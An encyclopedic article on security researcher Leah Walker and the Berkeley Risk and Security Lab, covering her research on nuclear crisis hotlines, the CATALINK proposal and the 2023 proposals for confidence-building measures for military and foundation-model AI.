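# Leah Walker: career and work at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

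## Walker's career and the Berkeley lab

Leah Walker is an international security researcher who directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL) at the University of California, Berkeley. The lab is part of the university's Goldman School of Public Policy and studies how technology affects security, with projects on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Its stated aim is to bring academic research on technology and security into policy circles worldwide, while serving as a shared resource for the campus, other scholars, government and business. Walker came to Berkeley from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit on the American West Coast, where she worked on the communication links that nuclear-armed governments need in a crisis. Since then, she and her co-authors have written proposals for confidence-building measures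 for AI.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce hostility, prevent escalation and improve trust. Examples include telling a rival about a missile test in advance and setting up a hotline, a dedicated communication link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Neither takes weapons out of service, so rivals can sometimes agree on such steps when they can't agree on a treaty.

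Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers, especially nuclear ones, have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. A weapon can undermine it without being fired, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a motive to launch early. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more severe through steps that nobody intended to have that effect, as when a commander mistakes an exercise for an attack and responds. In *To the Point of Failure*, Walker and Wehsener (2022) see this danger growing because states are modernising their nuclear arsenals while arms control weakens, and each side finds it harder to tell what the other intends.

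### From IST to Berkeley

Walker's public record starts in 2020 with project work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). On 4 December, IST (2020) named her one of the first three holders of its Future Digital Security Leaders Fellowship, an early-career scheme funded by Craigslist founder Craig Newmark and his charity. Her subjects were nuclear risk reduction, digital threats to democracy, and nuclear command, control and communications (the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces). She was also studying how nations respond to accidents in complex systems, an interest that reappears two years later in the IST report on why crisis communications fail.

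The announcement describes the fellowship as a chance for Walker to begin a career in national security and mentions no earlier post. Neither the announcement nor the later biographies at Berkeley and Lawfare mention Walker's education.

Before moving to Berkeley, Walker was a Senior Defense Associate at IST. According to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024), she worked there on emerging technologies, nuclear crisis control, nuclear command and control, competition between states over technology and industry, and media warfare. The report does not date the post, but two IST reports she co-wrote came out in 2022. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022), published in July, maps the hotlines between nuclear-armed states. Her study with Alexa Wehsener, published in November, examines how such links break down.

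The same annual report lists Walker as Assistant Director of the Berkeley lab. The report is dated April 2024, but its list of students who had earned a certificate in security policy stops at 29 December 2023, and the staff entries may be just as old. Walker's undated author page on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, gives the title Lab Director. In 2024 Lawfare published an article by Walker and co-authors on states sharing the results of AI tests, so the page may go back to that year. Walker most likely became director around 2024. Lab Director is the more senior title and very probably the current one.

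### How the lab began

Andrew Reddie, a political scientist at Berkeley, launched the lab in 2022 with $1.86 million in seed money from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* describes the lab as a centre for studying existential threats from frontier military technologies. According to the document, the lab would study how emerging technologies will affect war and peace, how competition between superpowers complicates those effects, and what governments can do about the risks of military use of autonomous technologies.

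Founders Pledge argued for the grant mainly because few organisations outside government worked on these risks. Reddie's circle already had a record on them. Its members had worked with the State Department on how building AI into nuclear command and control affects stability, and had helped shape the Project on Nuclear Gaming, which used games to study how new technologies affect nuclear stability. They had also collaborated with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military AI. Founders Pledge named CBMs as a possible AI governance tool for the lab to study, so they were on its agenda from the founding, and Walker joined work that Reddie and others had begun.

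Founders Pledge also thought the lab would be more willing to criticise government programmes than research centres that depend on government money. Its example was Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, in which he faults policymakers for exaggerating and misunderstanding the supposed arms race. But Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant, and the lab has closer ties to government than the comparison implies. According to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, a consortium of the US Department of Energy has supported some of Reddie's research, and the lab runs training courses for American military and security officials. The institute, to which the lab belongs, signed a research agreement with the FBI in April 2023 and listed the lab among the campus groups that would take part. The lab is therefore not fully independent of federal money, but none of this shows that anyone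 there has held back a criticism, and in 2026 Reddie and a colleague openly criticised the Pentagon.

Founders Pledge placed the lab within the Center for Security in Politics, with ties to the Goldman School and the School of Information, while the 2024 annual report lists it under the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance. Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security and former president of the University of California, heads both the center and the institute. Founders Pledge also named three faculty directors alongside Reddie at the lab's start: Napolitano; Michael Nacht, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense; and Chris Hoofnagle, a scholar of law and technology.

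### Who does what

Reddie is the lab's founder and faculty director, and Walker is its director. At an American university, a faculty director is ordinarily a professor who sets a group's academic direction and is accountable to the university for it, while a staff director runs the programme day to day. Walker's biographies list research subjects but not duties, so the exact division of work at Berkeley can only be inferred. The lab's 2023 calendar gives a good idea of how much work there was to manage.

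That year the lab held three workshops, with partners that included OpenAI's geopolitics team, UNIDIR and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The February workshop with OpenAI covered confidence-building measures for AI. Another, in October, covered the future of arms control and was followed by a public event with Mallory Stewart, then the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for arms control. In December the lab ran two wargaming sessions at UNIDIR to show the UN body a new way of exploring problems. Students in the lab's Nuclear Policy Working Group were compiling an encyclopedia of arms control agreements and risk reduction mechanisms. The annual report also records 19 journal articles.

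Wargames are the lab's most distinctive method. Players act as decision-makers in a scenario, and the organisers record their choices. Analysts use wargames because the events they study, such as a nuclear exchange over Taiwan, have never happened, so there is no data on them. Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, a Berkeley colleague, objected in March 2023 that most wargames can describe what players did, or show that two things went together, but are not designed to show what caused a decision, which is usually what policymakers want to know. Experimental wargames are meant to address this problem. The organisers change one feature of the scenario, such as the weapons available, between otherwise similar groups of players and compare their choices. No design can remove the limitation that players know nobody will die.

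### The research portfolio

The lab sorts its projects into three areas. One, Defense Analysis and Strategy, covers alliances, rival militaries, weapon systems and doctrine. Its projects in the 2024 report include work on how the Australian, British and American bureaucracies are carrying out the AUKUS security pact, politics inside the Chinese military, and the production of plutonium cores for warheads.

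Technology, Governance, and (Inter)national Security is the area closest to Walker's best-known work. Its research starts from doubt that existing ways of governing dangerous technology will last. The report's two examples are the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons and New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which ran to 2026. Researchers study what might replace such arrangements: arms control with Russia and China, the different ways states withdraw from agreements, confidence-building measures between nuclear powers, norms for cyberspace, and rules for military and commercial AI. The area also covers safety testing of technology.

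The remaining area, Industrial Policy and Strategic Competition, covers what governments do to make their industries stronger than a rival's. It includes nuclear power, the defence industry and the role of commercial space companies in wars.

By 2024, the lab's portfolio extended well beyond the research on existential threats that Founders Pledge had funded, and included work on submarine sales. AI was part of all three areas. The lab examined how militaries build AI and autonomy into their systems under the first, CBMs and AI governance under the second, and export controls and AI assurance (ways of establishing that a system performs as it should) under the third.

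Walker's interests span these divisions. The annual report lists her main subjects at the lab as emerging defence technologies, nuclear and strategic weapons, and industrial policy and competition in technology. It does not list AI governance, although she has co-written proposals on it since leaving IST. Someone who came to AI from work on missiles and hotlines will tend to see it as another military technology that rivals must manage together, and the proposals' use of CBMs fits that outlook.

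The lab has continued to work on the United States and China. On 24 October 2025 the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (2025) announced a project with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, to map where Chinese and American AI development is heading and the escalation risks it brings. The lab's post names no staff, so it doesn't show whether Walker is involved. On 27 October the lab was due to host a talk by the researcher Hui Zhang on the history of China's nuclear weapons from 1955 to 1996. In the same week it published a piece on how AI makes common kinds of cybercrime faster and cheaper.

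### Reddie, Shoker and other colleagues

Reddie earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2019, after a master's degree at Oxford and earlier degrees at Berkeley. *Andrew Reddie*, a profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, lists him as an associate research professor at the Goldman School working on nuclear weapons policy, cybersecurity, AI governance and innovation policy. He has worked at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two of the national laboratories that serve the American nuclear weapons programme, and holds non-resident fellowships at both.

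Reddie described his approach to risk in *Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Year-long Cyber Threat Map*, a Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast episode from June 2026, when he was still faculty director. He treats the risk of a cyberattack as threat times vulnerability times consequence. A water treatment plant that has automated most of its work and gone from a hundred people on site to five is more vulnerable because attackers have more ways in. The consequences of an attack are also greater, because the staff who might have caught a fault before it spread are gone. AI tools increase the threat by making attackers more capable. Anthropic had examined 832 malicious actors who used its models, and Reddie accepted its finding that many were advanced, but he cautioned that people who choose to attack with AI may have been more skilled than the average criminal to begin with.

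Sarah Shoker, the lab's Senior Research Scholar in artificial intelligence, previously led the OpenAI geopolitics team that joined the lab for the 2023 workshop. At OpenAI, she studied how AI affects international stability. Her later move to the lab gives it inside knowledge of how an AI company works, which academic security researchers seldom have. It also means the 2023 proposals and the lab's current AI research come from a small, overlapping group of people.

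In early 2026, Reddie and Shoker set out their views on military AI in the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon*. They were responding to a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Shoker called the designation government overreach. Reddie thought it was strange, since the Pentagon could have renegotiated the contract, let it expire, or paid a penalty to leave.

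Reddie and Shoker began with different views of the technology. Reddie placed military uses of AI on a spectrum. Logistics and sorting sensor data were at the harmless end, followed by drafting battle plans, choosing targets, and finally drones that pick out and bomb a tank with no human involved. He put most of what Anthropic's model did for the government near the harmless end. Shoker was more worried about the middle, and thought Anthropic's two prohibitions set a low bar because software that helps officers make decisions was the nearer danger. American forces in Iran could reportedly select a thousand targets a day, and Shoker doubted that human reviewers could check them properly at that pace. Reddie asked whether the language model had changed how targeting worked or had only put a new interface on older software. Shoker answered that outsiders could not tell yet.

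Jane Darby Menton, a research scholar at the lab in 2024, wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge on the Iran nuclear deal and works on arms control and the regulation of new technologies. Ritwik Gupta, an AI policy fellow at the parent institute, did doctoral research in AI at Berkeley while working at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. In a June 2023 article, Gupta argued that hypersonic glide vehicles have little effect on strategic stability by themselves, but become a serious threat when a state pairs them with a system that sends weapons part of the way round the Earth in orbit. Gupta's reason was that the combination is faster than an intercontinental missile and harder to track.

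## Walker's work on nuclear hotlines

In April 2021, Walker, then a fellow at IST, and Sahil Shah of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, published *Zoom Won’t Stop A Nuclear War* in *Foreign Policy*. They argued that communication delays helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union so close to war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a message could take up to half a day to travel between the American and Soviet embassies. They also pointed out that some nuclear-armed states still had no direct line to one another at any level, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy Magazine* (2021). Fifteen months later, Walker and Andrew Facini published a map of the existing lines.

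### The atlas

Walker and Facini made the *Atlas of Crisis Communications* as part of IST's effort to find practical gaps in nuclear crisis control. It covers only lines between nuclear-armed states, so it omits the links between the two Koreas. They planned another atlas for lines to states without nuclear weapons. They used only public information, so some entries are educated guesses. For example, they inferred the entry for the United States and Britain from more than 75 years of military cooperation and hints from British sources. They asked readers to report anything they had missed.

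The maps cover Europe and the North Atlantic, the Pacific and North Asia, and South Asia, and they mark links as active or inactive. These labels are useful because governments announce new hotlines more readily than lapsed ones. For example, Walker and Facini describe the American-Russian line for Syria as discontinued and write that communication on the Israeli-Russian one has effectively ceased. But the maps have no category for a working line that nobody uses, which is the main problem between Washington and Beijing.

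The atlas has 26 entries, but they connect only ten of the 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states. Some gaps are harmless. Britain and France, for example, can talk without a special line. It is more worrying that North Korea has no listed line to any other nuclear power and that Pakistan has lines only to India.

### Four hotlines

The Washington–Moscow link is the oldest. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, dates the agreement to 20 June 1963 and the start of service to 30 August. Although nicknamed the red telephone, it began as a teletype system. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellites, which were working by 1978, and in 1984 to add fax, which was working by 1986. In 2007 they created a computer network for email, which began operating on 1 January 2008.

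The line between the American and Chinese leaders took much longer to arrange. Miller recounts that American officials included the idea in their preparations for talks with China in 1971, expecting that Beijing could easily accept it. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to it in 1997. Walker and Facini found no sign that anyone had ever used it, even in 1999, when NATO forces accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a quick explanation from Washington might have helped. The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in 2008 and have rarely used it.

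India and Pakistan have a link between their foreign ministries for exchanging information after a nuclear incident or a misunderstanding. Walker and Facini date it to 2004 and write that experts assume it is obsolete. However, their note for this entry cites a 1998 article, which is too early to show what became of the link. Miller described the link in the present tense in 2020, so its status is best treated as unknown. Signs of neglect are better supported for other South Asian hotlines. The Indian and Pakistani militaries used a noisy, unreliable line for decades before a reported upgrade to fibre optics, and a terrorism hotline agreed after the 2008 Mumbai attack may never have come into service.

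In Ukraine, by contrast, the United States and Russia took only days to set up a deconfliction line, which connects militaries operating near each other so that neither mistakes the other's movements for an attack. Walker and Wehsener link to a *Wall Street Journal* item about the line published on 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion began. The two countries had already run such a line in Syria, and both had an immediate interest in keeping their forces apart.

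The atlas is less reliable on dates, because its text and tables sometimes disagree with each other or with Miller.

| Link | Atlas text | Atlas table | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow | 1963 | 1964 | 1963 |
| Britain–Russia | After the Cuban missile crisis | 1996 | 1967 |
| Russia–China, leaders | 1996 | 1988 | 1998 |
| US–China, leaders | 1997 | 1997 | 1998 |
| US–China, cyber | No date | 1990s | 2016 |
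| NATO–Russia | Cold War, revived in 2015 | 1966 | 2003 |

Several of these look like slips. The atlas's source for the American-Chinese cyber line is a 2016 summary of talks, so a date in the 1990s is hard to believe. The two dates for the American-Chinese leaders' line could both be right if the presidents agreed in principle in 1997 and their governments completed the agreement in April 1998. For NATO, Walker and Facini mean a line between senior commanders, while Miller means a different line, between NATO's secretary general and the Russian defence minister.

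### Whether hotlines work

The 1967 Arab-Israeli war is the best-documented test of the hotline, because the messages are now public. Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides and exchanged twenty messages over the line. Miller finds that President Lyndon Johnson used it to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel. The hotline helped the leaders arrange a ceasefire, but it also made the crisis worse for a few hours. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson responded by moving the American Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis eased at least partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

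Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the 1971 India-Pakistan war to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller still favours hotlines as an inexpensive precaution for when ordinary diplomacy is too slow.

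The communication scholars Taylor and Bean are more doubtful in their review *Close Calls* (2022). The 1963 agreement did not require either side to use the hotline, and states don't have to report when they do. Outsiders therefore can't count the crises that hotlines defused, or the ones that ended peacefully without them. When Soviet warning systems falsely reported incoming American missiles in September 1983, the Soviet military did not use the hotline to check. Taylor and Bean also cite the strategist Desmond Ball, who noted that nobody had tried using the hotline to control escalation or end a war, two of its official purposes. Ball expected it to fail at both because it was not built to survive a nuclear exchange.

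The historical record therefore suggests that a hotline lets leaders send clear messages quickly, which they could not do in 1962, but does not ensure that those messages are calming.

### The argument from Ukraine

Walker argued for hotlines at a time when the war in Ukraine made them harder to defend. IST's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022), an 18 May post that the atlas's notes credit to her, opens by conceding that crisis links between nuclear powers had neither tempered nor solved the war, and she grants the same about Syria. There was no public indication that the American and Russian leaders had used their hotline since the invasion, and the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had spoken to his Russian counterpart only once in that time, on 13 May.

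Walker still thinks the lines are valuable, mostly for preventing a separate war between Russia and NATO. They let each side warn the other, negotiate and share information when a misunderstanding could have drawn them into direct combat. She also thinks that just knowing they can reach each other almost instantly steadies both governments. She recommends setting up a deconfliction line at the start of any conflict, because such lines are easy to add and often appeal to all sides.

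Walker writes only that the lines "may have" limited escalation. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. She names no message about Ukraine that did so, and Washington and Moscow had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other even without a hotline. The lines do seem to have lasted, though. *Securing the Signal*, a 2025 IST report by Steins, cites an October 2024 Reuters story in which Russia said its emergency hotlines with the United States and NATO remained in place.

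Walker also acknowledges that a hotline takes a lot of work. Governments have to negotiate how to use it, staff have to rehearse, and engineers have to keep it up to date. A president used to encrypted texting is unlikely to turn to a slow teletype in an emergency. Every existing line between nuclear powers connected only two parties, which is awkward in a crisis that involves three or four.

### When nobody answers

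The most serious objection to hotlines is that they don't help if the other side ignores the call. Walker raises this objection in the IST post and says it is most pressing in the war in Ukraine and the American-Chinese military relationship. She answers that governments should use the lines regularly. Walker and Wehsener developed this answer six months later, arguing that routine contact builds trust, clears up small ambiguities and makes the system familiar before anyone needs it. They argue that in Syria and Ukraine, each military knew exactly how to reach the other if something went wrong.

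Their own account of how hotlines fail shows where the answer runs out. They sort failures into four kinds:

- Operational failures come from neglect, such as poor maintenance or staff who have forgotten the procedures.
- Accidental failures are unexpected breakdowns. On 11 September 2001 Vladimir Putin tried to reach George W. Bush, but the White House could not get through to the president's plane.
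- Adversarial failures are deliberate attacks, such as jamming, hacking or North Korea's demolition of its liaison office with the South in 2020.
- Institutional failures occur when the equipment works but people don't use it.

Deliberate silence is an institutional failure, and Walker and Wehsener give the example of Chinese officials who don't answer when Americans call. They then choose five failures that governments could fix fairly easily, mostly through maintenance, rehearsal and clearer procedures, but deliberate silence is not one of them. Practice and procedures can help an officer who isn't sure whether he is allowed to answer, but they help much less when a government has decided not to answer.

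One reason for such a decision may be fear of deception. Walker and Wehsener report the view of Tong Zhao, a panelist at an IST event, that China worries about rivals using crisis lines to spread disinformation. In *Playing Telephone*, Walker (2022) had already collected hoax calls to leaders, starting with one in which Fidel Castro lost his temper at a supposed Hugo Chávez. IST presented the collection as evidence that habits such as using WhatsApp are not secure enough, and that leaders need better screening and encryption. Those measures would help to establish who is calling, but they would not resolve the worry Zhao describes, because a verified caller can still lie.

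Later work at IST has strengthened the objection. Steins cites China's refusal to respond after the 2023 balloon incident, and a Chinese working paper from the same year that supports better crisis communication only once broader security conditions improve. Walker wants hotlines because rivals distrust each other, but on the Chinese view the distrust has to ease first, and engineering cannot resolve that disagreement.

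Steins is also more critical of the Syrian line, which Walker had treated as a model. It worked at first, but Russia later began using it for vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's messages. Eventually Russia used it to warn American forces to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but the Russians misread this and attacked anyway, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. Steins proposes voluntary rules, such as answering at any hour and avoiding escalatory messages, but accepts that mistrust would make them slow to negotiate. A government that wanted to stay silent could also ignore them.

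IST returned to the problem at a workshop in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Its *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) summarises a talk by David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, on the gap between how hotlines should work and how they perform in a crisis. According to this account, even the most resilient military link will fail if one party hesitates to respond. The remedies it gives are existing relationships, spokespeople with authority to talk, and leaders who delegate that authority in advance. This supports Walker's advice about preparation but also concedes the objection.

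The participants then played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear powers. Damage to undersea cables cut off the internet and secure military communications, and further failures followed. Players increasingly could not tell deception from technical faults, and they needed to do so before choosing between diplomacy and force. Some tried social media and public speeches, but others had little reason to believe those messages. Intermediaries were more credible but could be too slow. The findings are preliminary, but they give some support to the idea that losing contact makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Because the exercise began with equipment failure, it offers less guidance on what happens when the equipment works but a leader won't talk.

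### CATALINK

CATALINK is IST's proposal for a hotline connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, most of whom now rely on separate two-way lines or have none. Leaders would type short messages on a simple device called the Puck, and an interface called the Broker would choose a route for each message. The messages would travel over a permanently active mesh network, which has many relays so that it can still deliver them if some are destroyed. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), written with two partner organisations, traces the idea to a 2019 workshop at Stanford, where the former Google security executive Eric Grosse suggested it. The planners intend CATALINK to supplement existing hotlines, and they want its hardware and software to be open source so that rival governments can inspect them for hidden weaknesses. Walker's documented role was promoting the idea. She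 and Shah wrote in 2021 that it was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, and her later study with Wehsener drew on research funded through the project. According to IST, Germany and Switzerland have agreed to support CATALINK through 2027, but in March 2026 the institute still described it as a blueprint.

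## The 2023 proposals for confidence-building measures for AI

Walker's hotline research was about governments that misread each other in a crisis. Software involved in military decisions can make this problem worse, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine caused what it sees. In February 2023, the Berkeley lab and OpenAI's geopolitics team held a workshop on adapting confidence-building measures (CBMs) to foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, including military ones. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the workshop's proceedings, was published that August and proposed seven measures. Walker was one of its 23 named authors.

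### The workshop and its authors

Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then designed possible measures in breakout groups. Some chose to remain anonymous. Ten of the named authors list an AI company as their affiliation (five OpenAI, two Anthropic, two Hugging Face and one Microsoft), seven list Berkeley or its lab, and six list policy research groups. None lists a Chinese or Russian institution, so the proposals are largely a Western view of what rivals might accept.

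Walker's share of the work is hard to determine. Shoker and colleagues mark only Shoker and Reddie as significant contributors and list everyone else alphabetically. In a note, they credit all the authors with substantive contributions through ideas, writing or editing, but don't specify who did what.

Walker's name is more prominent on a short summary of the proposals for a general audience, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published on 10 September 2023. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Reddie, Shoker and Walker, 2023) has the same title as the proceedings but adds a call for implementation plans, with timelines, separate roles for companies and governments, and named staff with the authority to run each measure. The Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance lists a September 2023 "report" by the same three people, which is almost certainly the same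 piece because its description matches the summary's opening.

### Why voluntary measures

The main example in the proceedings predates modern AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew continued to believe this even after the system corrected it. The commander of a nearby American warship had worked out that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not tell the Vincennes. Outsiders can't easily tell a mistake like this from a deliberate attack. AI could make such mistakes more likely by speeding up targeting and making the reasons for a recommendation harder to see.

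A treaty is not well suited to this problem. The UN talks on conventional weapons cover only weapons that the forum has identified, which leaves out text and image generators even though these can influence a conflict. Developers also discover some of a model's capabilities only after training it, so negotiators could not list them all in advance.

Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on because fewer parties have to negotiate, and a government unwilling to risk its credibility on a treaty may accept a voluntary step. The parties can start small, add detail as the technology changes, and turn whatever works into formal rules.

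Shoker and colleagues also think that states can cooperate on safety without giving away performance, because researchers work on the two separately. A model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. That distinction is less clear for military systems. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already described the difficulty in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If a country helps a rival test its military AI properly, the rival may end up with more effective weapons.

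The flexibility of these measures also makes them easy to abandon. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) lists selective compliance, deception and shifts in domestic politics as common problems. Outside AI, such measures have a mixed record. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent their clashes in 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms.

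### The seven measures

A crisis hotline for AI would let one government ask another who or what was responsible for an incident. Governments could also use it to state in advance which actions they would not tolerate. It would build on existing military communication lines and is meant to reduce the risk of escalation through misunderstanding. Shoker and colleagues concede that it may work only if both sides already agree on the dangers of foundation models and on the value of talking. They give the example of China's silence after the 2023 balloon incident, which one researcher they cite attributes to a fear of being blamed for a mistake. They add that, with three major military powers, one could exploit the crisis communications of the other two.

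Incident sharing follows the practice in aviation and healthcare, where organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The participants suggested a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, with a possible focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. This could begin with informal meetings between companies or need an international body similar to the teams that respond to cyberattacks. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident, since the term could cover events as different as the discovery that a model can design a biochemical agent and a disinformation campaign run with an ordinary model. They also could not settle why anyone would report an incident, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. The database would also need funding and a trusted third party with enough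 staff to check the entries.

Model, transparency and system cards are documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and the results of red teaming (probing the model as a hostile user would). They reduce uncertainty about what a model can do without giving outsiders the model itself. For military uses, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the danger of operators relying on the system too much, because this information would help outsiders interpret an accident. They cite the controversy over a 2021 UN report that described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon.

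The cards are hard to verify. Many describe the base model, but the public can use only a version with further safety training, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results. A rival government might also exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Officials may not find the cards, which in 2023 were often on programmers' websites and written in technical language.

Content provenance and watermarks address forgery. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender, and later fakes may be able to hold a conversation. Provenance tools attach a cryptographically protected record of a file's origin and edits, while a watermark hides a statistical pattern in the output, such as an unlikely sequence of words. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks fail easily. Paraphrasing can remove one from text, image compression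 can remove some from pictures, and a forger can add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Some states may also prefer content that nobody can trace to them. Even so, a government can decide on its own to label what it produces for diplomatic and security purposes.

Collaborative red teaming brings companies, governments and outside experts together to look for a model's dangerous capabilities. It requires little knowledge of machine learning, so diplomats and officers can take part and see the risks for themselves. Participants also rely less on the developer's word than readers of system cards do. One precedent is Locked Shields, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, which attracted more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. But NATO members and their partners already trust one another more than the United States and China do.

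In table-top exercises, participants talk through their response to an imagined accident. The exercises are meant to prevent confusion in a real crisis by showing each side the other's emergency procedures and sensitivities. Rivals could start with unofficial meetings of experts, and UNIDIR is one possible host for exercises. A lack of trust is again the main limit, since rivals can find even a simulation difficult to organise.

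Sharing datasets and evaluations is meant mostly to limit the spread of weapons. Companies would pool examples of dangerous requests, such as questions about chemical or nuclear weapons, and use common tests to check that their models refuse them. Small companies that can't afford many outside experts would benefit most. American arms export rules restrict sharing some of this information with foreigners, so many companies test only with material the rules don't cover. Refusals also cover only known dangers, so a model could still help with a compound that nobody had thought to include.

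### A malfunction near a border

A hypothetical case shows how the measures fit together. One country flies a surveillance drone along a disputed border, using a foundation model to interpret the sensor data and suggest routes. The model makes an error and the drone crosses the border. The neighbouring country sees the drone but can't tell whether anyone ordered it to cross. Puscas uses a similar accident to show why context matters, because a planning mistake may not affect relations between two countries, but a stray drone at a tense moment can have grave consequences.

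Some of the measures would have given the neighbour useful information before the flight. A system card could have documented that the model makes this kind of error in bad weather, which would make a malfunction more believable. The neighbour's experts might have seen the error themselves if they had taken part in red teaming, and they could have learned how often it happens from shared evaluation results. A dataset of dangerous requests would not help here because it concerns which requests a model refuses. After a table-top exercise, the neighbour's officers would know whom to contact and how long an investigation usually takes.

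Once the drone has crossed the border, the government that owns it can use a hotline to tell its neighbour within minutes that nobody ordered the incursion. If a video then appears showing a general announcing an attack, the neighbour can check whether it carries the provenance record that the other government attaches to its real statements. A missing record would be a reason for caution, but it wouldn't prove that the video was fake. Later, an incident report could explain the fault, and the neighbour could compare the explanation with its own radar data and check its own drones for the same flaw.

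This makes an accidental crossing more plausible but does not prove it, and it could also help a government that sent the drone deliberately and wanted an excuse. In discussing watermarks, Shoker and colleagues recognise that states often exploit ambiguity to avoid blame for hostile acts. The measures are therefore most useful when both governments want to avoid a fight, and much less useful when one is testing the other.

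### Earlier proposals and the role of companies

Proposals for CBMs for AI predate 2023. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed them as a way to manage the risks of military competition in AI. The following year, Horowitz and Scharre offered a long list of measures for discussion, including common testing standards, visible markings on autonomous systems, areas closed to such systems, and human control over every nuclear launch. An earlier paper by Wehsener, Reddie, Walker and Philip Reiner on AI in nuclear command and control also discusses CBMs. Shoker and colleagues cite it for the idea that even adversaries could develop basic safety tests together.

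Horowitz and Scharre's best-known suggestion is an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet deal regulating dangerous manoeuvres by the two countries' ships. It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave near foreign forces, and it might include a hotline. In one respect this suits the stray drone better than a system card does, because the neighbour can see whether the drone follows the rules even though it can't inspect the code. The United States and China have signed similar agreements for crewed ships and aircraft, but incidents have continued.

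Those proposals were mainly for governments and their armed forces. Puscas mentions industry only as one of several groups that might take part. Shoker and colleagues give companies a much larger role because companies develop most foundation models, and write that either AI labs or governments could carry out the measures. Reddie and colleagues describe the contribution as extending the subject from AI in military systems to AI in wide civilian and military use, with measures designed specifically for foundation models.

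This was a useful correction, since a government cannot describe the flaws of a model it neither built nor tested. But several of the measures were already company practice. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and AI companies had made commitments to the White House on watermarks and provenance. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suggestions were already under development as consumer protections. Their new claim is that the same disclosures can help keep the peace between states. There is little evidence for this, and a company that discloses its model's flaws still cannot say how an army will use it.

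The participants were also unsure why governments would join. One suggestion was to offer shared data and testing facilities to states that accept monitoring, but the United States and China already have plenty of data. Weaker states might suspect that the measures would leave them further behind. Diplomats can also hardly reassure a rival about capabilities they don't know their own country has.

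### Incident sharing and system cards in 2026

The US raised incident sharing with China three years later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. They described mistrust and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles, though experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

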